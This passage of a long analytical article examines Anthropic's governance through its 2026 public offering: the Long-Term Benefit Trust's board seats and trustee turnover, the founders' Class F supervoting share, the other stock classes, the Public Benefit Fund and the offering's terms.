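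Rolfes puts OpenAI's valuation at 26 to 34 times annualised revenue, but OpenAI is an imperfect comparison because it has also had a board that put a mission ahead of investors. The two companies' revenue figures may not be comparable either. Rolfes notes that Anthropic counts everything customers spend on Claude through cloud companies, including the part those companies keep, which makes its valuation look lower relative to revenue.

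Investors were also paying for their repayment preference and whatever protection the 61% rule gave them, so the price could be high even if they disliked the trust.

Daniela Amodei had said in 2023 that Anthropic might be wrong for people who cared only about returns. The valuation does not reflect the views of any fund that stayed away for that reason. Demand for shares was so high that Anthropic could fill its rounds with the investors who objected least to its having goals other than returns.

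Those who did invest may have expected the trust to do very little. The Series E, F and G investors bought their shares before directors elected by the trust held a majority of the board. The Series H investors bought theirs afterwards, but had seen only a few weeks of the new majority.

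## 2023 to 2026: how the trust came to elect a board majority

Directors elected by the trust first made up a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it. By then the trust had held the right to elect a majority for about seventeen months. Anthropic's fundraising had brought that right forward by two and a half years, more than half of which passed before the trust's directors held a majority.

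### When the right took full effect

The Final Phase-In Date was to come eight months after Anthropic's board found that the company had raised $6 billion, or on 24 May 2027 at the latest. Anthropic did not announce when its board made this finding, so the date can only be inferred. According to TIME, the trust was due to gain its third seat in November 2024, which suggests that the board made the finding eight months earlier, around March 2024.

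The funding totals fit that estimate if the board counted only money it had received.

| By the end of | New investment | Total, counting announced sums | Total, counting cash received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Series C | $1.45 billion | $1.45 billion |
| September 2023 | Amazon promises $4 billion and pays $1.25 billion | $5.45 billion | $2.7 billion |
| October 2023 | Google promises up to $2 billion | $7.45 billion | $2.7 billion to $4.7 billion |
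| March 2024 | Amazon pays the other $2.75 billion | $7.45 billion | $5.45 billion to $7.45 billion |

The cash totals are ranges because the dates of Google's payments are not public. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, from late 2023, put the total raised at $7 billion, which evidently included money promised but not yet paid. If the charter also counted promised money, Anthropic would have passed $6 billion in October 2023, and the trust could have had its third seat by June 2024. Amazon's payment in March 2024 is the simpler explanation for the timing, though the board may instead have waited a few months before making the finding.

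Amazon paid that money through convertible notes, and stock sales alone came to much less than $6 billion, so the board must have counted these loans as funds raised. Amazon had no vote, but it therefore probably did more than any other investor to hasten voting stockholders' loss of the right to elect most of the board.

Secondary accounts give dates about a year apart. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, says the terms for amending the trust changed in November 2025, whereas TIME dates the third seat to November 2024. Both can be right, because the vote needed to amend the trust rose on the first anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date. Other descriptions were out of date. In October 2026, Kahn (2026) still wrote in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* that the trust would "eventually" have the right to elect a majority.

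### Who elected each director

The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent, in late May 2024. An Anthropic spokesperson had told TheWrap in late 2023 that the trust already had the right to fill one of the five seats, so the trust had left that seat empty for at least six months.

| The trust's right | In force from | Director | Joined |
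| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One director of five | 2023 | Jay Kreps | May 2024 |
| Two of five | July 2024 | Reed Hastings | May 2025 |
| Three of five | November 2024 | probably Chris Liddell | February 2026 |
| Four of seven | not announced | Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 |

Kreps was elected to the board shortly after Stein-Perlman suggested that the trust might be powerless, and at the same time as Muehlhauser, the Series A investors' director, stepped down. One reader suspected that Anthropic had rushed the announcement to answer the criticism, though Stein-Perlman thought the timing was a coincidence. Some were also unsure whether Kreps had taken the empty fifth seat or Muehlhauser's, since the board still had only four members afterwards.

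The trust very likely chose Kreps. Anthropic said so when he joined, and it described Muehlhauser's departure as separate. In January 2026 Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, credited the trustees with appointing both Kreps and Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell, a former Trump White House official, when it announced his appointment on 13 February 2026. loops infers that the trust elected him, because the charter gives the trust four of the seven seats and stockholders elected the other three directors: Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital.

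Stein-Perlman guessed instead that Anthropic counted Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors. Her seat was due to pass to the trust in November 2024, and the trustees could have left her in it. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board" fits either account, because Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were only three of the seven directors and a majority needed a fourth. Liddell is more likely to be the fourth, because "appointed" would be a stretch for a co-founder who was on the board before the trust had any say, and because loops's account also matches the charter of September 2026.

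The trust's majority lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. This left three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. Anthropic announced its $65 billion Series H six days later.

Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, generally lets the chief executive break tied board votes if he is also a director. While one of the trust's seats was vacant, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the two other directors elected by stockholders could therefore win a vote against all three of the trust's directors. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but it was still empty on 7 October. In its S-1, filed later that month, Anthropic described the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which is true even when one of their seats is vacant.

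### Changes among the trustees

The trust also had at least one vacancy among its five trustee seats from December 2023 until Stubbs's appointment in October 2026.

| Date | Joined | Left | Trustees afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Shah, Matheny, Bahl, Christiano and Robinson announced | | 5 |
| December 2023 | | Jason Matheny | 4 |
| April 2024 | | Paul Christiano | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | | 4 |
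| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | | 4 |
| August 2026 | | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | | 4 |

The trust's longest period with vacancies ran from April 2024 to June 2025, when only three trustees were in office. During that period, the trust gained the right to elect its second and third directors. Matheny had left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for a government job. Their reasons do not reflect badly on the trust, but they do not explain why it took more than a year to replace either man.

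Cuéllar's departure raises a question about the trust's independence, because he left after seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. When he joined the trust, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, and had been a justice of the California Supreme Court. He probably did not have the executive job in mind then, since he was planning to return to Stanford that summer when Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment.

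Trustees cannot hold Anthropic stock, but a trustee who hopes to work at the company later still has a financial reason to favour it. The published rules do not mention a waiting period before former trustees can take jobs there. Nothing suggests that this incentive affected Cuéllar's conduct, but Anthropic could easily reduce the concern by barring trustees from working at the company for a year or two after they leave the trust.

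### The argument over empty seats and expertise

Critics complained that these appointments took too long and that the trust was losing its knowledge of AI safety. Defenders replied to the first complaint that the charter allowed the trust to elect directors from certain dates but did not require it to elect anyone on those dates. One defender, who had served for about a decade on non-profit boards and the bodies that appoint them, thought it reasonable to spend a few months finding the right person. Another pointed out that a good candidate might first have to sell shares in a competitor or wait out a restriction after government service. The trustees might also have had a list of people they could appoint at once in an emergency.

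This is a fair defence of a delay of a few months, but it is less convincing for the second and third directors, who arrived about ten and fifteen months after the trust gained the right to elect them. Anthropic raised $46.5 billion in its Series E, F and G rounds before the trust's directors had a majority. An emergency list would help only if the trustees recognised the emergency early enough, and a director who joins during a crisis has to rely on what the executives say about it.

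Stein-Perlman regarded Matheny and Christiano as the trust's two AI safety experts, and he thought their departure would be especially worrying if the trust did not replace them with people with similar knowledge. He also wished a director focused on safety had succeeded Muehlhauser, who had worked on AI governance. By the autumn of 2026 the four trustees came from global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. None had made a career in technical AI safety, though Anthropic's S-1 still lists that field first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have.

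Anthropic gave a separate reason for each choice:

- Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, and has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Anthropic cited the growing connection between AI and national security.
- Shah said the trust needed Cuéllar's knowledge of law and international affairs because AI was changing the balance of power between countries.
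- Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Daniela Amodei expected him to improve Anthropic's understanding of how AI affects workforces and economies.
- Stubbs helped to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Kahn reports that Amodei praised his record of following evidence against prevailing opinion, while Shah mentioned his leadership of large scientific projects.

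These are good reasons to want each of them, particularly now that Anthropic's models affect banks and armies. But they do not answer the critics' point that someone on the trust should be able to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous. One critic noted that loss of control over AI systems seemed less well represented than foreign policy or economic disruption, but conceded that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so he at least takes the danger seriously.

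The directors came mostly from business. Anthropic said Kreps would bring experience building technology companies and help it develop products for business customers. This was an oddly commercial recommendation for the first director chosen by a body meant to counterbalance commercial pressure, though the announcement also mentioned his commitment to responsible AI.

The case for Narasimhan is stronger. Daniela Amodei pointed out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Drug companies routinely spend years testing products they would like to sell immediately, and sometimes abandon them after spending a great deal. Those decisions are closer to the ones the trust was created for than anything in the other directors' business careers. By the time of the S-1, he and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee, according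 to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Neither is an AI researcher, so they depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them what a model can do.

A board can hire technical advisers, and directors may most need the confidence to disagree with a chief executive, which people who have run large companies are likely to have. But directors also need to know when to disagree, which is difficult on a technical subject without someone independent to ask.

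### Whether the trust has affected a financing

No public record shows the trust blocking, delaying or changing an investment in Anthropic, or affecting any other large decision. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (2026) left open whether his appointment would change "a single decision." On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) who could refuse when safety and commercial interests conflict.

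Outsiders can see the trust use its power only when it elects directors and trustees. The trustees also privately advise the board and executives. They make no public filings, and Anthropic does not publish their recommendations. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy promised the board and the trustees quarterly reports on whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, so they had regular opportunities to object in private.

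Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. The charter then in force gave the trustees only advance notice, so this is right only if "block" means winning a board vote, or if one of the unpublished agreements contains a veto.

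An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had three seats. The trust could not do so directly, but it would elect a majority of the directors, and that majority could dismiss the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought something like Altman's dismissal could happen at Anthropic too. Paul Rubillo, a Series C investor, was more relaxed and saw "some level of security" in the trust, though he added that the situation was new to investors.

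The trust is not known to have intervened, so an open fight over money is unlikely to have happened. Anthropic's internal disagreements sometimes reach the press, as Amodei's message about Gulf investment did, and it would have been hard to hide that the trust had stopped a multibillion-dollar round. The lack of known interventions also suggests that the trust had not yet caused investors any identifiable loss, which may have made later rounds easier to sell.

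It is much weaker evidence that the trust had no influence. Executives may have dropped a proposal because they expected the trustees to dislike it, or changed its terms after a private conversation. Or the trustees may have approved of every deal. Outsiders could not distinguish attentive trustees who agreed with management from inattentive ones.

For nearly all of this period, the trust's directors could not have stopped a financing by themselves. The trust had elected one of four directors, Kreps, in 2024, and two of five after Hastings joined. Its directors could have outvoted the rest of the board only in the 38 days between Narasimhan's arrival and Kreps's departure. Anthropic was probably negotiating the Series H during those weeks, and there is no public account of how any director voted on it.

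## June to November 2026: new share classes before the public offering

Four days after announcing the Series H, Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its S-1 to the US securities regulator. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) disclosed only that it proposed to sell common stock to the public and had not set a price or number of shares.

A public listing threatened several of the rules that had kept control of Anthropic stable. As a private company, Anthropic could block stock sales to buyers its board disliked, but anyone can buy shares on a stock exchange. Preferred stock usually converts into common stock when a company lists, so the early investors would lose their separate votes and their board seat. Selling new voting shares would also dilute the founders' votes. The trust would still elect four of the seven directors, but whoever held the ordinary votes would elect the other three and decide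 every other matter put to stockholders.

### From the draft to the public filing

By late September, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that Anthropic was preparing to give Dario Amodei and the other co-founders stock with extra votes. Two people familiar with the matter said the stock was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that seven founders sharing a stake equally each hold a modest amount, and that even their combined stake would give them limited voting power among public shareholders.

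Anthropic amended its charter in September. A Delaware company ordinarily needs approval from both its board and its stockholders to do this, so Anthropic must have asked its stockholders. The September version did not yet include the founders' extra votes. After reading it, loops expected a second, more interesting amendment just before the offering closed, which is when the founders' share was created. The private stockholders had to approve that amendment too, but people who bought shares in the offering had no say in it.

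Reuters saw a copy of the draft in late September and described most of the new structure in a story that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October. In its announcement that day, Anthropic (2026) gave the planned stock symbol, ANT, but did not report how stockholders had voted. The offering closed on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026).

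It is unclear whether the old supermajority provision governed the vote. The provision protected the charter's terms on Class T stock. Creating a new share for the founders did not change the trust's right to elect directors, so Anthropic could reasonably have treated it as an ordinary amendment. It could have treated the merger of the trust's 1,000 shares into one the same way, since the merger did not change the trust's powers.

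Adding a new way to overrule the trust would be different, because it would weaken the Class T stock itself. If Anthropic added one and the thresholds published in 2024 still applied, the change needed one of the charter's two supermajority votes and the approval of three-quarters of the board. With one of the trust's seats empty, board approval would have required the support of at least two of the three directors the trust had elected.

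The early investors had a strong reason to agree to whatever the offering required, because they got shares they could eventually sell to anyone at a public price. In exchange, they gave up a board seat, their priority in payment and, in some cases, a separate vote on changes to the trust.

### Five classes of stock

The new charter has five classes of common stock, which Anthropic summarises on the cover of the S-1.

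| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits | Conversion or expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | the public, the founders and most other stockholders | one per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote | yes | does not convert |
| N | mainly strategic investors, and the Public Benefit Fund | none, except where the law requires them | the same as Class A | generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
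| T | the trust, which holds one share | elects and removes most of the directors | none | no expiry date |
| F | the Founder LLC, which holds one share | 50.1% of the general vote | none | ends if fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | a few matters only | none | the S-1's cover gives no end date |

The "general vote" covers matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

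Class A is the only class the public can buy. Each share carries one vote, but Anthropic warns in the S-1 that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote." *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) states that nobody will be able to outvote Amodei and six other people.

Class N continues the non-voting stock that Amazon and Google accepted when Anthropic was private, but a buyer of Class N shares, such as a pension fund buying from Google, will generally receive Class A shares with votes. The buyers of FTX's non-voting shares in 2024 got no vote for directors. The number of voting shares can therefore grow as strategic investors sell. This reduces the voting power of each existing Class A share, because all Class A shares divide the same 49.9% of the vote, but it doesn't reduce the founders' voting power.

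Class E is unusual because it gives employees votes they do not have to buy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these as votes on "specified protections." Anthropic first planned to authorise the class when the offering was complete. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, moved this to immediately before completion, so the class was in the charter by the time public investors owned their shares.

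### How one share outvotes all the others

Most founders who keep control of a listed company hold shares with a fixed number of votes, often ten each. In the earlier example of Facebook-style stock, a founder with 10 shares at ten votes each had 100 of 190 votes, or 53%. If that company sells another 100 ordinary shares, the founder's portion falls to 100 of 290 votes, or 34%, and the founder loses control.

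The number of votes on the Class F share is not fixed. It is whatever number makes up 50.1% of the total. If all the Class A shares together have V votes and the Class F share has F, then

F = 0.501 × (F + V), so F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × V, or about 1.004 × V.

With 1,000 Class A votes outstanding, the founders' share carries 1,004 votes. If the company issues another 1,000 Class A votes, the founders' share rises to 2,008 votes without the founders buying more stock. Anthropic can therefore raise any amount of money by selling voting stock without reducing the founders' majority. In the private rounds, high valuations and non-voting shares had served the same purpose less reliably.

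A bare majority is enough for most decisions but not all. If a rule required 85% of the general vote, as one of the old routes for changing the trust did, the holder of the Class F share would need about 70% of the Class A votes to pass a proposal but could always block one alone.

The share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its initial members, according to Popular AI, are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has also called a co-founder, is not among them. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, quotes the company's response that it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

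A majority of the members decides how to cast the Class F votes, so four people can direct all of them. If most of the founders can't agree, the votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders favour it by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also divide 60% to 40%. The Class F votes then don't change the result, and the Class A holders, who include the public and the founders, decide the matter.

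Such a deadlock should be rare, because seven people who all vote yes or no always produce a majority. It can happen only if a member abstains, the vote is between more than two candidates, or a departure leaves an even number of members.

Ya Libnan reports that founders can lose their place in the LLC by leaving, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause." *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Class F share goes away once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. With only three members, two people could direct a majority of the general vote.

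In the Reuters account, however, the share begins to expire, with a transition period, when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. If a founder who leaves can be replaced, the share could outlast all seven of them. Mowshowitz expects the share to let the founders largely run Anthropic "indefinitely", though he also expects the trust to take over once enough of them are gone.

### The founders' votes compared with their money

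Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion for all seven. Amazon's stake was 14.6% of the outstanding stock and worth about $161 billion at $83 a share, which implies that about 13.3 billion shares were outstanding after the offering. Each founder therefore owned 1.8% of the outstanding stock, and the seven together owned nearly 13%. Lichtenberg's figures for the Public Benefit Fund imply a total closer to 17 billion shares, probably because they include shares that Anthropic will issue when employees exercise options and lenders convert their notes. The founders together owned about 10% of that larger total.

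The founders also hold roughly a fifth of the Class A votes, excluding the known non-voting holdings of Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund. This gives them another 10% of the general vote, for a total of about 60% with their Class F shares. Without Class F they would have about 20%, a strong position, but a few large funds could outvote them.

Each founder has pledged to give 80% of this stock to charitable causes. After those gifts, the seven would own about 2.5% of the outstanding shares and still control 50.1% of the general vote. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away as much as 98% and keep a say in how the Class F share is voted. If all seven did so, they would own 0.25% of the outstanding shares.

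| | Founders' part of the outstanding stock | Votes from the Class F share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the offering | about 13% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 80% | about 2.5% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 98% | about 0.25% | 50.1% |

With ordinary founders' stock, founders who sell or donate their ten-vote shares usually lose the votes, so their power falls along with their wealth. That gives stockholders some comfort, because the people in charge have a lot to lose. Anthropic, however, now has two controlling groups, the trustees and the founders, whose power does not depend on owning stock.

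The founders will probably still care about the share price. Even after giving away 98% of their stock, each would have kept shares worth about $400 million at the offering price, and they have a reason to want the shares they promised to charities to be valuable too. But after the pledge, a founder who turns down money for the sake of safety personally loses only a fifth of what they would have lost without it.

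Donating shares may not always transfer their voting rights. Rijo reports that contracts filed with the S-1 show Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities.

### Who elects the directors

Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust has held the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. The other three seats changed in the offering, but the trust's share of the board did not.

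| Seats | Before the offering | After the offering | Once Class F ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four | the trust | the trust | the trust |
| Two, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei | common stockholders | Class F and Class A together | Class A |
| One, held by Yasmin Razavi before the offering | voting preferred stockholders | Class F and Class A together | Class A |

Because the Class F share has a majority of the general vote, the founders can fill all three seats that the trust does not fill. The venture investors therefore lost the only seat they had been able to choose themselves since the Series C. The third director was still unnamed when Reuters saw the draft. Razavi or another investor might hold the seat, but only with the founders' support.

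The investors' director had already lost some power. In the March 2025 charter, certain matters needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. loops found no such clause in the September 2026 version. That version kept only a provision protecting preferred stockholders against dilution from certain new issues of stock, such as employee option plans, unless their director approved. An unpublished agreement with investors probably gave the director further rights, but such agreements normally end when a company goes public.

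The trust's four-seat majority may also be less secure than it appears. Zinner notes that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. If that approval belongs to someone outside the trust, such as the founders or the other directors, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors. The other party could not install its own director in the fourth seat, but it could keep the seat empty by rejecting candidates. That would leave three directors on each side, as happened in the months after Jay Kreps's departure.

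Once the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Stockholders will then elect about a third of the directors each year. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a raider who wins one election gains only a few seats. Most large American companies gave them up this century in favour of annual elections, which make directors more responsive to stockholders on matters such as executive pay.

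Anthropic would have staggered board terms in addition to the trust's majority. An investor who bought most of the Class A stock might need two or three years to win all three of the stockholders' seats, and would still face four directors from the trust. The founders' departure would make the trust the strongest body in the company, but would not make Anthropic easy to buy.

### How the trust can now be changed or overruled

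On ordinary matters, the founders and the trust can each block the other. Delaware law generally requires both the board and the stockholders to approve a merger or a change to the charter. If the trust has filled its seats and its four directors vote together, they can keep such a proposal from reaching the stockholders. If it does reach them, the founders can vote it down. The trustees can stop a sale only through their directors, because the Class T share has no vote on general matters.

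The founders cannot use the Class F share to remove the trust's directors. Its 50.1% applies to the general vote, from which the S-1 expressly excludes the election and removal of Class T directors. The founders also cannot rewrite the charter on their own, because the board would have to propose the change. They would need some special power to overrule the trust against its directors' wishes.

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust "with the employees." The cover of the S-1 is consistent with this. Employees have a class of stock with no economic rights and votes on only a few matters, and Anthropic probably would not have created it unless those matters were important. They could well include changes to the trust, which would fit Popular AI's phrase "specified protections."

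Mowshowitz makes the claim in a list of his ten main conclusions but gives no percentages there, and the two Reuters accounts do not mention the power. So it is unclear whether employees vote as a separate class, whether a simple majority of them is enough, or whether Class A holders must also agree. If united, the founders and staff could fairly easily meet a rule that required only the founders and half the staff, but they would need a public campaign if it also required two-thirds of the Class A votes.

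In the September charter, loops found no clause that would let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops therefore presumed that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent was in the unpublished Trust Agreement.

In *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman had considered a similar reading of the older charter and set it aside. The two accounts may therefore differ because they interpret similar wording differently, so the difference does not prove that Anthropic strengthened the trust in between.

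| Version | Who could change or overrule the trust | Trustees' consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 charter, as Stein-Perlman read it | founders and investors by one of two supermajority routes, with 75% of the board | not needed |
| September 2026 charter, as loops read it | several classes of stockholders by supermajority | needed |
| After the offering, as Mowshowitz read the S-1 | founders and employees together | not needed |

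Anthropic could not have carried the 2024 rule over unchanged. One of the rule's two routes depended on the Series A and other preferred stock, which the five-class structure no longer includes. The other required 85% of all general votes, counted together. If Anthropic had kept that threshold and counted the Class F share, the founders would have needed about half of the Class A votes in addition to their own.

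If Mowshowitz is right, the biggest change is in who has to agree with the founders. Under the old rule it was mainly outside investors, and ordinary employees had little say. Now employees have the deciding say, and outside investors may have none.

That would change the purpose of the clause. Fried and Reiter defended the old version as a "kill switch" for investors. If founders and employees control it, the clause does not give investors the same protection. Investors would have to hope that the founders shared their objections, though founders and staff with large stockholdings often would.

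Employees are a plausible check on the founders, since many of them understand the technology better than any trustee or fund manager, and some joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety. But the founders manage them, and they own stock that a long delay could make less valuable. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, employees might well side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023.

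The S-1 also allows for the trust losing its stock. According to KSL, even if Class T passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic explained that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." The purpose would still formally bind the directors, but Anthropic created the trust because it did not think their legal duty was enough.

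### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund, which holds roughly a twentieth of the company in the form of 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

The fund is a direct cost to stockholders and, unlike the cost of the trust, is easy to calculate. If the shares were new, someone who owned 1% of the company beforehand owned about 0.95% afterwards, and received in return only whatever goodwill or public benefit the fund produces.

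Class N shares carry no votes, so whoever runs the fund can't use its stock to influence an election. When the fund sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer to pay for its work, those shares will generally become Class A and gain votes within the public's 49.9%.

The founders' pledges are larger, at 80 per cent of their combined stock, or about 1.34 billion shares worth some $112 billion at the offering price. But these shares belong to the founders, so giving them away costs other stockholders nothing. The pledges also depend on the founders following through, whereas the fund already has its shares.

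Both may help the public even if the trust never overrules anybody, but they distribute the profits from AI and do not affect how carefully Anthropic develops it. A fund whose wealth consists of Anthropic stock also gains when the company does well, which gives one more party an interest in Anthropic's commercial success.

### What a controlled company may do

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. The term ordinarily applies when one person or group has more than half the voting power to elect directors. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from several rules meant to keep a board independent of management. They do not need a majority of independent directors, and they do not have to leave executive pay and director nominations to independent directors. They still need an independent audit committee.

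Reuters, in the story KSL carried, attributes Anthropic's status to the trust's power over the board. The exemptions are optional, and Anthropic has used at least one to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating and governance committee. Reed Hastings, whom the trust elected, is the lead independent director.

The choice is a little awkward because that committee also has a role in the trust. According to Zinner, existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote but must give the committee advance notice. A founder therefore sits on the committee that is told about the trust's choices before they take effect. The notice requirement doesn't let the committee block an appointment, and Anthropic's executives could already comment on candidates under the trust's original rules. Still, the exemption exists because exchanges assume a controlling owner will look after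 its own interests. Here, an independent trust's control of the board excuses the company from independence rules that would have limited its executives.

### Protection from the public, or from the trust

Anthropic justifies the redesign by saying that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." On this view, Class F protects the company from the new public stockholders. Index funds, hedge funds and small investors who bought in November 2026 never agreed to a mission as Jaan Tallinn and the other early backers did. Without Class F, they could have elected three of the seven directors, who would press for faster growth at every board meeting. They could also have refused to approve any later change that the trust and founders thought necessary.

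While Anthropic was private, the founders very probably held enough votes to block a change to the trust. Selling a large amount of voting stock would have reduced their share of the votes, so Class F can be seen as mostly preserving a power they had long held informally. It also spreads power over seven people, whereas SpaceX's offering earlier in 2026 concentrated it in Elon Musk.

Extra votes for founders are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, which show that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because founders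 with an outstanding company can demand better terms, so it does not show that insulating founders improves a business.

A less flattering interpretation is that the founders gained power at the trust's expense. Before the offering, the trust elected most of the board, and no one else held a majority of any kind. The founders now have a permanent majority of the general vote, the power to fill every board seat the trust does not fill and, if Mowshowitz is right, a way to overrule the trustees without asking an outside investor. Popular AI notes that the arrangement concentrates authority in a small group whose judgments may shape Claude for years.

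People who trust the founders may not mind, but Anthropic created the trust partly so that the outcome would not depend on anyone's good intentions. The Reuters account gives a recent example of what can happen when founders can ignore other shareholders. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised them at annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg's votes had let the company ignore those shareholders, who in that case wanted more caution.

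The evidence on elections better supports the protective interpretation. Class F mainly reduced the voting power of future public stockholders and the preferred investors, while the trust kept its four seats. Whether the founders also took power from the trust depends on the terms for overruling it and on who must approve the director in its fourth seat.

The speed of an employee vote would matter too. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a model they thought unsafe. If the founders could organise a vote within a week, they might reverse the decision about as quickly as OpenAI reversed Altman's dismissal. If it took several months, the directors would have time to appoint a successor and complete their safety tests, and the founders would have to persuade employees who had seen the results.

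## November 2026: the public offering and what investors said

With the new share classes settled, Anthropic began marketing its stock on 10 November 2026 and sold it eight days later for more than it had first asked. Public buyers paid $93.5 billion for about 8% of the company and roughly 7% of the general stockholder vote. They got no vote on the four directors the trust elects.

### From the price range to the sale

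Anthropic (2026) first offered 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each. The company was selling 801.4 million, and existing stockholders were selling the other 23.6 million. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that these stockholders were the seven co-founders. Together they received just under $2 billion at the final price, for about 1.4% of their stock. The sale barely reduced their control, which comes from the Class F share.

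In the week before Anthropic launched the offering, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% after Democratic gains in the midterm elections led investors to fear stricter regulation of AI. In *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, Nolan (2026) writes that the top of the price range was well short of the $2 trillion that some news outlets had reported weeks earlier.

Anthropic amended its prospectus the same day. Its annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion in late September. It also warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which is roughly a doubling of the pace, driven largely by AI automating research. Anthropic said that no current model had reached this threshold and that it was considering policy changes "to keep humans in control of frontier model development." Anthropic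 created the trust for situations like this, in which its directors might have to choose between caution and revenue. Anyone who read the filing therefore had notice that such a choice could come soon.

Despite the warning, by the Sunday before pricing investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering. That ratio probably overstates demand, because large investors often ask for more stock than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. But demand was strong enough that on 18 November Anthropic (2026) raised the price to $83 and the number of shares to 980 million.

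Anthropic told buyers that this was an unusual investment. Dina, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company asked them in the prospectus to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms."

### The suppliers' private placement

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers without the registration that a public sale requires. All seven buyers were companies in its supply chain.

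| Buyer | Paid | Class N shares | What it supplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10 billion | 120.5 million | cloud computing and chips |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | 120.5 million | chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | chips |
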